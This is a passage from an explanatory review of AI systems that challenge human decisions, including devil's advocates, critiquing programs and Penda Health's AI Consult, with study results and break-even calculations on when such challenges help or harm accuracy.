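Arguing against RiskComp led to slightly higher accuracy than arguing against the majority (p = 0.064), and live discussion led to slightly less reliance on wrong recommendations than opening questions did (p = 0.063). Both differences could be due to chance. With only two possible predictions, the target matters only when RiskComp and the majority disagree. If both predict that the defendant will reoffend, an advocate against either one argues that he won't. If they disagree, an advocate against RiskComp argues for the majority's prediction, and an advocate against the majority argues for RiskComp's.

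The best-performing advocate in this experiment therefore often defended what the group already thought. That makes sense with a model that is right 56% of the time, but it could be harmful in a hospital with a better system. Suppose the physician thinks the man has an embolism and the system correctly recommends "dissection". An advocate arguing against her answer would bring up the blood pressures in his arms, while one arguing against the system would tell her that dissection is rare and that the flight explains everything.

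Other explanations from Chiang and colleagues are that GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to change a majority's mind, or that its objections may have made people less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were indeed shorter when the live advocate argued against the majority than when it argued against RiskComp.

Groups with a live advocate against RiskComp were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest. On a five-point scale, their members rated their success at 4.11, compared with 4.42 in groups that got opening questions about RiskComp. They rated the usefulness of what their teammates told them at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups with no advocate. They also wrote about 198 more words than the control groups. In the management experiments, too, the groups that made better decisions were less satisfied. Lower confidence may simply be more realistic on a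 task where the model is right little more than half the time.

The chat logs show how people can stop engaging with a devil's advocate. It corrected some real mistakes, such as a claim that a 21-year-old defendant was a juvenile, but it also repeated itself and kept asking about facts that weren't in the defendant's profile. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A physician, however, could follow up on some questions about missing facts by examining the patient again.

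### Junior members and novice designers

In many workplaces, the person most likely to see a mistake has the least power to point it out. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation with 48 Koreans in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior earned a bonus, and the researchers gave the junior reasons to prefer a bolder choice. Each group made one business decision without AI and another with a GPT-4o devil's advocate that objected about every eight messages.

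With the advocate, satisfaction with the quality of the decision rose significantly among both juniors (from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale) and seniors (from 5.72 to 6.19). Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, hardly changed. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the decisions improved. In the groups that predicted reoffending, people's opinion of their performance and their accuracy moved in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of decision quality.

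*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), by the same team (Lee, Kim and colleagues), describes a system in which some of the advocate's objections are sincere. A junior member can privately send a disagreement to the advocate, which rewrites it and presents it to the group as its own. A nurse who had noticed the difference between the man's arms could raise it this way without contradicting the physician in public. When nobody sends a message, the advocate makes up an objection.

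This second feature protects the junior, because the others cannot tell whether a person raised an objection or the software invented it to keep the discussion going. But the physician would probably look again if she knew that a colleague at the bedside was worried, and the system hides this from her. The researchers warn that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases. They describe the system but report no experiment.

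Han and Martelaro tested an AI agent that raises objections to a person's design. They had 45 design students sketch a new version of a city website for reporting potholes, graffiti and similar problems. After a first draft, a third of the students reviewed their own work, and another third read written instructions for thinking about who might object to it. The agent gave the remaining third eight objections, in two rounds of four, on behalf of people such as city staff or older residents. All the students then revised their drafts.

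| Average per student | Own review | Written instructions | AI opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| "Did you reconsider what makes a design effective?" (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

Students who faced the opponent edited significantly more ideas than those who reviewed their own work, but not significantly more than those who read the instructions. The instructions were a page of questions, which produced most of the reconsideration and required almost no resources. The opponent's advantage was that its objections were specific. One student had planned a chatbot that would resolve every problem online. After the opponent brought up older people without smartphones, the student had the chatbot pass residents on to a call centre.

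The study did not have experts judge the designs, so it does not show whether more editing made them better. It does show two ways people can weaken a challenge. The agent let students mark ideas they did not want criticized, and 11 of the 15 did so, some to protect their plans to use AI. Several students also felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent. Han and Martelaro see a danger in this, since having an idea survive invented objections is no substitute for asking the people who will use the website.

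### When a good argument defeats a right answer

Highlighted words and short questions from GPT-3.5 are weak opposition. The main risk of this design is that it can persuade someone to abandon a right answer, and that risk is more serious with newer models, which produce much better arguments.

Whether an advocate does more good than harm depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the person's first answer is right. Let t be the share of wrong answers that the objection leads people to correct, and d the share of right answers that it leads them to abandon. If the advocate objects to every answer, accuracy changes by

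(1 − p) × t − p × d,

so the advocate helps only if

t ÷ d > p ÷ (1 − p).

This resembles the break-even condition for relying less on a system, but uses the person's own accuracy instead of the system's. People who are better at the task have more right answers that a challenge could make wrong. A physician who is right about 85 patients in 100 becomes more accurate with a devil's advocate only if it corrects her wrong answers at more than 5.7 times the rate at which it makes her right ones wrong.

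An experiment on persuasion gives a rough idea of t and d. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers earned money for right answers, and the human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

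| | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone had an accuracy of 70.2%. Claude raised that figure by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued against the truth.

A devil's advocate would have argued for the right answer only when the quiz taker was about to choose the wrong one, and for the wrong answer only when the quiz taker was about to choose the right one. If arguing for an answer people would have given anyway changes nothing, then out of 100 answers, Claude as a devil's advocate would have corrected about 12 of the 30 wrong ones and changed about 15 of the 70 right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy would have fallen from about 70% to 67%. With human persuaders as devil's advocates, accuracy would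 have stayed the same.

By this calculation, Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, correcting 41% of wrong answers and turning 22% of right answers wrong, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. But at the quiz takers' level of accuracy, it needed a ratio of about 2.4 to 1 to break even. If the same rates applied to the physician who is right 85% of the time, her accuracy would drop to about 73%.

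That last figure is an illustration, not a forecast. An expert who knows the subject and can examine the patient should be harder to mislead than someone taking a quiz, and might also correct her mistakes more readily. Liu and colleagues' persuaders were also trying to win, whereas a hospital could instruct its advocate to make only true statements. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that true positions had an even smaller advantage over false ones. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser and could then change their answers. The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to argue for. True positions were more persuasive than false ones only when participants had been very confident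 in their first answers. If t and d are equal, a devil's advocate helps only people who are right less than half the time. A physician who is confident in a correct diagnosis may therefore be fairly unlikely to be argued out of it, but the risk is higher if the physician is unsure.

Experience with a language model protected people from its wrong arguments only if they learned the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, a model that had always argued for right answers persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive. Emergency physicians often don't learn how a patient's case turned out, so they may rarely find out how good an advocate's objections are.

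People can also learn to discount an advocate too broadly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Competent people who work with a devil's advocate will have this experience often, and may then pay less attention when it has found a real mistake.

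The strongest evidence on how persuasive current models are comes from four experiments with nearly 7,000 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first, people in Britain discussed a political proposal by text for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement before and after. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and earned bonuses for succeeding. Among people who had opposed the position they heard argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

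The questions were about policy opinions and had no right answers, so the results don't give values for t and d, but they do suggest what makes a model persuasive. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had made things up.

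Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline may reassure someone worried about elections, but it comes too late to help a physician who acts on her diagnosis within minutes.

Keeping the advocate's messages short would probably reduce both t and d, since people seem to respond to true and false claims alike. The advocate would then do less harm but also less good, and if it did more harm than good before, it still would. To change that balance, false objections have to be easier to reject than true ones, so ease of checking matters as much here as it does for explanations. To make checking easier, a designer could require the advocate to name one finding on the chart that the diagnosis does not explain.

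## Objecting only when the system finds a fault

A devil's advocate that must name a finding the diagnosis doesn't explain has to do so for every patient, even when the diagnosis is right. A critiquing system, or critic, can give no output when it finds no fault. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines critics as programs that take a description of the problem and the user's partial or final answer, and return a critique of that answer. A traditional expert system, a program built from specialists' rules, takes only the description and returns its own answer.

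A critic's objection is informative in itself because the critic, unlike a devil's advocate, can stay silent. If the hospital's critic objects to "embolism", the physician has some reason to doubt her diagnosis even before she reads the objection. The strength of that reason depends on how often the critic objects to right and to wrong diagnoses, and on how often the physician is wrong.

### Programs that commented on a physician's plan

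*Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994) illustrates the idea with two surgeons. An inexperienced surgeon treating a man with a gunshot wound in the abdomen plans a CT scan to find the bleeding, then surgery. His senior colleague interrupts to say that an X-ray would give the same information faster, and that he should probably X-ray the chest too, in case the bullet travelled upward. To give this advice, the senior surgeon has to know what the junior one intends and why, as well as what he would do himself.

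The first program called a critiquing system was ATTENDING, which commented on plans for anaesthesia. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Perry Miller, 1983) reports that it was in experimental use for teaching anaesthesia residents. Miller wanted to avoid systems that in effect tell physicians how to practise medicine. Anaesthetists often have several acceptable ways to treat the same patient, and the choice can depend on their experience or on details that are hard to put into a program. According to Gertner, Miller worried that if a program announced the right plan, some doctors would follow it without evaluating it, and others would stop using it because they kept disagreeing with it.

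ATTENDING stored the choices in an anaesthetic plan as a hierarchy of decisions and linked them to the risks of particular medical problems. It compared the physician's choices with those risks, suggested alternatives and wrote its comments in prose. It also confirmed the decisions it found acceptable, so it commented more than the critics this section is mainly about. Miller later built critics for high blood pressure, mechanical ventilation and the investigation of a rare adrenal tumour. Another critic, ICON, took a radiologist's chest X-ray findings and proposed diagnosis, and discussed how well the two fitted and what further findings would help. This kind of critique is close to what the physician treating the man with chest pain would need.

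ONCOCIN, an expert system that recommended cancer treatment according to established protocols, originally required physicians to justify every override. This irritated them so much that the developers turned it into a critic. The new version still worked out its own plan, but withheld it until the physician had entered hers. It then compared the two step by step and listed the significant differences. She could ask about any of them and see the rule behind ONCOCIN's choice, then the facts behind the rule. The developers mainly added a component to compare the plans and hardly needed to change the medical knowledge. Gertner points out that physicians had to request the critique item by item, which might be tolerable in a consultation before chemotherapy but not when a patient needs urgent care.

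A critic can find faults by solving the problem itself and comparing its answer with the user's, as ONCOCIN did, or by checking the user's answer against rules without solving the problem. JANUS, a program for designing kitchens, took the second approach. It displayed a message when a design broke a rule about building codes, safety or convenience, but it didn't have to work out where the stove should go. Hypercritic, which examined the treatment of high blood pressure in medical records, also used general checks. For example, whenever a physician started a new drug, it searched the record for reasons not to give that drug.

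The difference matters most when the physician and the system both diagnose embolism, because a critic that compares diagnoses then raises no objection. A critic with the rule "before an anticlotting drug, compare the blood pressure in the two arms" would still object, even if its own leading diagnosis was embolism. Rules like this cover only the dangers their writers thought of, but a system needs much less knowledge to apply them than to make a diagnosis.

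### How often critics find the faults

Gertner worked on TraumaTIQ, a program for critiquing surgeons' plans for treating severe injuries. It was built on an expert system called TraumAID, which recommended a plan as a guide but gave surgeons no further help once they departed from it. TraumaTIQ was meant to infer a surgeon's goals from the orders entered so far and comment only if it found a significant problem. Gertner wanted it to avoid telling surgeons what they already knew, what any surgeon would know, or that the program rated another option trivially higher. It had to comment quickly, because an objection to an order is most useful before anyone carries the order out.

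In an earlier study, expert judges rated the care patients actually received as unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases, compared with four for TraumAID's plans. Common problems included risky tests done without good reason, missing treatments and urgent steps taken too late.

The completed work on TraumaTIQ, also titled *Critiquing*, compared the program's comments on 97 real plans with those of three trauma experts. TraumaTIQ made 48.3% of the comments that only one expert had made and 70.27% of those that at least two had made. If agreement between experts is a sign that a fault is real, the second figure is a rough estimate of how often the program detects real faults. To judge how seriously to take a comment, a surgeon also needs to know how often the program comments on plans that have nothing wrong with them.

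A similar study compared Hypercritic with eight physicians. It made fewer comments than they did and missed several kinds of problem entirely, but its comments agreed well with their opinions. A surgeon might prefer a critic like this, which is seldom wrong when it objects, even though it misses more problems.

### Tests on blood antibodies

Stephanie Guerlain's team tested whether people make better decisions with a critic, which none of those comparisons shows. The participants were medical technologists identifying antibodies in patients' blood. Laboratories do this so that patients don't receive donor blood their antibodies would attack. The technologist works through a series of test results, ruling antibodies out and in, so a program could either do the work or check it at many intermediate steps.

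Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, compared those two roles directly in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. (The date is probably that of online posting, and the work probably dates from the 1990s.) One design completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. The other monitored technologists as they did the analysis themselves and criticized their steps. Technologists made 29% more errors with the first design than with the second.

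The "brittleness" in the title is the tendency of expert systems to fail on cases their designers didn't foresee. When a program does a step for the technologist and gets it wrong, she may never look at the results for that step. With a critic, as with cognitive forcing, she has already looked at them and has her own answer to weigh against a mistaken objection. But on a case its designers didn't foresee, a critic may also fail to object to a wrong answer, leaving the technologist with only her own work to rely on.

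*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compares a critic with no decision support at all. Technologists who used the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases than the control group did (p < 0.000005). Chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the result is far stronger statistically than most results for other challenge designs. But most decision support improves on people working alone, so this was an easier test to pass, and it doesn't show that criticism works better than a recommendation. The pilot study is better evidence on that question but is much weaker statistically.

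Technologists in working laboratories also make fewer mistakes than people in experiments. *Procedural errors in antibody identification* (2020) notes that students and working technologists had made errors in experiments, such as missing antibodies or naming the wrong ones. It then followed 1,057 real analyses over a year. Technologists failed to follow the protocol in 41 of them (3.88%) but never reached a wrong answer, though the true rate of wrong answers could still be as high as about 0.3%. A critic that prevents many errors on four difficult test cases might have almost none to prevent in a laboratory like this one, and it would still raise false alarms.

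### What an objection tells the user

Bayes' rule gives the exact value of an objection. Let e be the chance that the user's answer is wrong before the critic has examined it. Let D be the detection rate, the share of wrong answers to which the critic objects, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of right answers to which it objects. After an objection,

odds that the answer is wrong = e ÷ (1 − e) × D ÷ f.

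The strength of an objection as evidence is therefore D ÷ f. Evaluative support calculates the same kind of ratio for a symptom, but here the hypothesis is "my answer is wrong" and the finding is "the critic objected". A devil's advocate always objects, so D and f are both 100%, the ratio is 1, and the user can learn only from the content of its argument.

A hypothetical critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 8. The table shows how it would perform over 1,000 decisions by users with different error rates.

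| User's error rate | Objections to wrong answers | False alarms | Share of objections that are right | Error rate when the critic is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 0.3% | 2 | 100 | 2% | 0.07% |

The critic is equally good in all three rows. Its objections become less likely to be right because better users give fewer wrong answers for it to catch and more right answers for it to object to by mistake. The last row uses the highest plausible rate of wrong answers in the antibody laboratory. At that rate, technologists would have to check more than 40 objections to find one mistake.

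An objection can be worth checking even when it is probably wrong. At a 2% error rate, the physician has to check about seven objections for every mistake she finds. That is well worth her time if each check takes only a glance at the nurse's note and the mistake would be giving an anticlotting drug to a patient with a torn aorta, but objections would have to be right more often to justify a scan for each one. Since an objection means only a 14% chance that her diagnosis is wrong, she should not change it without checking.

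Users are partly right to take silence as approval, provided that the critic's mistakes are unrelated to their own. In the first row, the chance that the user is wrong falls from 10% to 2.4% when the critic does not object.

Suppose again that the physician misdiagnoses 15 patients in 100 and the system misdiagnoses about 10, and that the critic objects whenever its diagnosis differs from hers.

| | Unrelated errors | System wrong only where the physician is, with the same answer |
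|---|---|---|
| Objections per 100 patients | 22 | 5 |
| Share of objections that are right | 61% | 100% |
| Physician's error rate when the critic is silent | 1.9% | 10.5% |

(The first column assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.) Shared errors make the critic's objections more trustworthy and its silence less so. A physician who used the second critic for a year would find it right every time it objected and might reasonably conclude that it was excellent, even though it missed two-thirds of her mistakes. She could not learn this from its objections, because the mistakes it missed are all in cases where it did not object.

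### When a critic does more good than a devil's advocate

The break-even condition for the devil's advocate needs only a small change. As before, p is the chance that the person's first answer is right, and t and d are the shares of wrong answers corrected and right answers abandoned after an objection. A critic raises its objection in only some of the cases, so accuracy changes by

(1 − p) × D × t − p × f × d,

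and the critic helps if

(t ÷ d) × (D ÷ f) > p ÷ (1 − p).

The invented critic's ratio of 8 makes this condition much easier to meet. For the physician who is right 85% of the time, t ÷ d had to exceed 5.7 with a devil's advocate, but it only has to exceed about 0.7 with the critic. The critic would help her even if its arguments were as persuasive against right answers as against wrong ones, because it objects to few of her right answers.

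If the critic's arguments were as persuasive as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in Liu and colleagues' experiment (t = 41%, d = 22%), her accuracy would rise from 85% to about 88%, whereas a devil's advocate would lower it. With these arguments, the critic would help anyone who was right less than about 94% of the time, but the devil's advocate would help only people who were right less than about 65% of the time.

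This calculation treats t and d as fixed, which favors the devil's advocate and the critic in different ways. People who know that an opponent always objects may discount its objections. People who trust a critic may give way more readily because its objection is evidence of a fault, which would raise both t and d.

### Alert fatigue

Physicians who see mostly false alarms stop paying attention to alarms, a problem called alert fatigue. Hospital software that warns about drug interactions is a familiar example. A physician with a 2% error rate who uses the hypothetical critic sees 114 objections in 1,000 decisions, and 98 of them are mistaken. If she begins to close them unread, t and d both fall towards zero, and the critic neither helps nor harms her decisions, though closing each objection still takes her a few seconds.

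A high override rate alone doesn't show that physicians are careless. With those figures, a perfect physician who investigated every objection would override 86% of them, not much less than the 100% for one who closed them all unread. To judge whether a warning works, a hospital has to know what happened after the correct objections, which may be a small share of the total.

A designer can reduce false alarms by making the critic stricter about what counts as a fault, but it will then miss more mistakes. A second version of the critic might detect only 50% of wrong answers but object to just 1% of right ones. For the physician with a 2% error rate, it would raise about 20 objections per 1,000 decisions, half of them right, and find 10 of her mistakes instead of 16. If she reads all the objections from the stricter critic but less than about 62% of those from the first, the stricter one will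 bring more real mistakes to her attention. Gertner's rules against trivial comments were an attempt to get this benefit.

Making an alert hard to dismiss forces users to respond, but it doesn't make the objection any more likely to be right. ONCOCIN's users had already complained about having to justify every override. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly compulsory drug-interaction alert in a randomized trial. The alert changed what physicians prescribed, but the trial ended early because of delays to treatment.

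Requiring a response is a good way to change behaviour, but physicians must then respond to false alarms too. If the hospital's software held back every order to which the hypothetical critic objected, and the physician had a 2% error rate, it would hold back six correct orders for every wrong one. The delay could harm the man with chest pain if he does have a clot in his lungs, because he would need the anticlotting drug soon. Compulsory alerts are easiest to justify where false alarms are very rare or a short delay is harmless, and neither is usually true in an emergency department.

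### Examining the reasons behind an answer

Unlike the invented critic, which examines only answers, *AI-Assisted Critical Thinking* examines the person's reasons. Tian and colleagues built and tested this framework, which borrows from the Recognition/Metacognition model, a theory of how people such as military officers make decisions under time pressure. According to that model, people first recognize a familiar pattern, then look for problems in their own argument and correct them if the situation allows.

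The physician would start by entering "embolism", ticking the findings that led her to it and stating how confident she is. Say she ticks the long flight, the shortness of breath and the racing heart. The system then uses a model trained on past patients to estimate the probability of embolism given only those three findings, averaging over the values that the other findings might have. It tests her argument by changing it:

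- An argument is incomplete if adding a finding she left out would noticeably change the model's confidence in her answer. The finding can either support or oppose her.
- An argument is unreliable if removing a finding she relied on would noticeably raise the model's confidence in her answer.
- There is a conflict if some other set of findings makes a good case for a different answer.

For a finding she left out, the calculation is

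change = P(her answer | her findings and the new one) − P(her answer | her findings).

If the model estimates a 70% probability of embolism from her three findings, and 35% once the blood pressures in the two arms are included, the change is −35 points (both percentages are invented). In the experiment, any change larger than four points in either direction counted as a problem.

Before the system shows the model's figure, she uses a slider to estimate how her own confidence would change if she added the blood pressures to her argument. The system then shows the figure and suggests a correction. If enough past patients in the training data match her findings, it also shows what happened to them, which gives her three estimates to compare. If the model's figure and the past cases are consistent with each other but not with her estimate, she has a reason to reconsider. If the past cases look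 odd, she may suspect that the data are biased. She can revise her answer, her reasons or her confidence before the next problem comes up. The system starts with the findings on which its assessment matches hers and leaves alternative answers until last, and it never shows the model's own diagnosis.

This partly solves the problem of shared errors. Even if the model still ranked embolism first given the whole chart, the arm readings would lower its confidence, so the system would flag them. The system could not do this if the model had never learned that unequal blood pressures matter.

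This critic objects readily because its thresholds, such as a four-point change, are low. To find a conflict, the system searches for the set of facts most favourable to another answer and checks whether the model's confidence in that answer exceeds chance, which is one in three when there are three options. Many right answers will fail this test because a one-sided selection of facts can make a fair case for almost any answer, so at this stage the critic behaves rather like a devil's advocate.

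### The house-price experiment

Tian and colleagues tested the system on 402 people recruited online in the United States. Participants sorted houses into three price bands, as in Le and colleagues' test of evaluative support, but each person saw 20 houses, described by eight features such as living area, age and kitchen quality. They judged the first five and the last five alone. For the ten in between, one group had no help, and the others got a recommendation with an explanation, evaluative support or the critic. Everyone gave an answer, the features behind it and their confidence before getting any help. The experiment therefore measures what criticism of people's reasons adds after they have already thought about a house and committed to an answer.

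| | Recommendation with explanation | Critic of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Switched to the model's answer after starting with a different one | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Mental demand (1–5) | 3.33 | 3.89 |

All four differences were significant. The critic reduced overreliance by 12.7 points and increased underreliance by 7.9, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Because the model was right on 80% of the houses, the drop in overreliance had to be four times the rise in underreliance for accuracy to break even. The changes would lower accuracy by nearly four points even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then found the right price, which is less likely with three options than with two. Tian and colleagues found no significant difference in measured accuracy between the critic and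 any other group, including people working alone. Recommendations and evaluative support both improved accuracy significantly over working alone.

Tian and colleagues call the critic highly effective at reducing overreliance. That description is fair, but people also wrongly ignored the model more often, and they had four times as many opportunities to make that error because the model was right on eight of the ten houses. The trade-off would be worthwhile if overvaluing a house by trusting the model did more than about 2.5 times as much harm as wrongly ignoring it. Also, each person's overreliance score depends on only the two houses the model got wrong.

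As with evaluative support, some of this "underreliance" is disagreement with predictions that participants never saw. The critic's users had to work out what its comments implied, while the other group could read the model's answer. The low switching rate suggests that many didn't find the comments decisive. People given evaluative support, which also hides the prediction, switched to the model's answer 39.3% of the time, almost as often as those given a recommendation.

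Participants mostly disliked the extra work and reported more effort than any other group. When asked to compare the critic with a plain recommendation, 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer preferred the recommendation and 22 preferred the critic. Those who liked the critic said it let them think for themselves first and kept the decision in their hands. Others found it confusing or said it made them doubt themselves. More doubt would be useful if it mainly concerned wrong answers, but the reliance figures show the critic also made people less willing to follow the model when it was right.

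### Who benefited

The critic's effect on overreliance varied widely between participants. Compared with a recommendation, it lowered overreliance by 0.77 standard deviations among those who said they were at least somewhat familiar with property markets, but made no detectable difference among the rest. The reduction was also significant among people with a university degree but not among those without one. It was largest, at 1.35 standard deviations, among people who called themselves very familiar with AI.

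People may need some knowledge of a subject to use criticism of their reasons. A person who has no idea what a good kitchen adds to a house's price can't easily judge whether the model has overestimated it. Similarly, Cabitza's group saw that experienced doctors gained more from the competing explanations in its judicial protocol than inexperienced ones did.

The evidence for these groups is weaker than the effect sizes suggest. Tian and colleagues divided people by five characteristics and repeated their tests within each subgroup, which makes it more likely that some results were significant by chance. Only 93 people, spread over four conditions, said they were very familiar with AI, and each of them saw only two wrong predictions. The difference by property knowledge was at least tested directly. Among people who used the critic, those who knew the property market relied on wrong predictions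 significantly less than those who didn't (p = 0.008).

The participants most familiar with AI did worse than the others when they worked alone and when they got recommendations, but they did better with the critic. They were the only group for whom the critic significantly improved any measure of accuracy over working alone, and that measure was the average of the accuracies for low-, medium- and high-priced houses. Tian and colleagues suggest that these people trusted AI too readily and that the critic turned their attention back to their own reasoning. But that can't explain their poor results without AI.

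A lighter version might suit more people. The theory behind the system includes a "quick test", in which the decision-maker asks whether further thought is worth the time, given the stakes and her uncertainty. The researchers left this step out of the experiment to test all the parts of the system. Once the system had found a problem, participants had to go through the questions, suggestions and data for it, however sure they were of their answers. A hospital could instead show only the most serious problem, raise the four-point threshold or let the physician skip the rest. These changes would reduce the work and probably the false alarms, but nobody knows how much of the reduction in overreliance would remain.

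The method also needs facts in separate, labelled pieces. A house has eight features, and a model can add or remove each one. But much of a patient's chart is free text, and a physician's reasons may not match any box on a form. A language model can comment directly on written reasons, and some clinics have since tested such feedback in live trials of systems like AI Consult. Tian and colleagues argue that criticism from a language model can sound plausible without reflecting how often things happen in the data, but they did not compare the two approaches.

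### Explanations phrased as questions

A much simpler design phrases an AI system's explanation as a question, "If [reason], does it follow that [decision]?", instead of stating that the reason supports the decision. According to Tian and colleagues, Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people were better at detecting logically flawed claims when they got questions than when they got statements.

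A question makes the reader check reasoning that she might otherwise accept. A physician who reads that the man has an embolism because he has just taken a long flight may accept the diagnosis without checking it. If the hospital's system instead displays the question "If he has just taken a long flight, does it follow that he has an embolism?", the obvious answer is no, and she has to think about what else would need to be true. This design adds one sentence to the screen, whereas the house-price participants went through a long conversation.

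When the system uses a question for every explanation, though, the question is not evidence of a fault, because the system asks about sound and unsound reasons alike. As with the devil's advocate, only the content of the question can help. The system also chooses which reason to ask about. A question about the flight can expose a bad inference from the flight, but it won't lead the physician to the blood pressures unless she looks for them herself. The critic of reasons also asks a question, but chooses it after examining her argument. It might ask how her confidence in embolism would change if she took account of the difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms.

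## Trials of error-flagging systems in clinics

Most experiments on challenge designs have used online participants or written cases. Clinicians have used AI Consult, a critiquing system, with thousands of real patients, so researchers could check whether it improved patient outcomes. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built the system for its clinical officers, who have three years of medical training plus a supervised internship and see patients on their own.

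### How AI Consult works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The officer types into the patient's electronic record as usual. Whenever she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends what she has written so far to the language model GPT-4o. The model's instructions cover Kenyan guidelines and examples of serious and trivial problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within about three seconds.

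- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which she can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern. She has to acknowledge a pop-up before she can continue, but she can leave her plan as it is.

An earlier version commented only when officers asked it to, and they used it in about 60% of visits. For the new version, Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick late in the design because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

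OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which an officer diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis but left out the anaemia shown by the blood test. AI Consult flagged the anaemia and suggested looking for its cause, such as iron deficiency or chronic disease. The officer then added "iron deficiency anemia" to the record. The flag exposed a real omission, but the published record lists no iron test, so the officer may have settled on a cause too soon.

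In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. The alert was useful because it prompted her to go back to the patient for information that was not yet in the notes.

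The system can use only what the officer writes. If she recorded the blood pressure in both arms for the man with chest pain, the model could flag the difference, but if nobody had measured the second arm, it could at best suggest doing so. It also receives her diagnosis before commenting on it, which can bias a model's answer towards the clinician's.

### The 2025 study of rated errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The headline count is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI lists 20,859 visits in one group where the paper has 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.

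To measure errors, 108 physicians, including 29 from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, or that it existed. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover the period from 1 March onward.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
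|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with about 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with about 57%.

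When two physicians rated the same record, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups more than it creates a false one. But a shared preference for fuller notes could create a false difference, and by the end of the study officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters compared with 490 in the other group.

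The table gives the share of visits with a rated error for each colour of AI Consult's final response. It includes visits where the system ran but clinicians did not see its responses.

| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Red was a useful warning of treatment errors, but green was poor reassurance, since raters judged that a third of the treatments given a green tick contained an error. The colours did not help officers spot errors in the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30% whether the final response was red, yellow or green.

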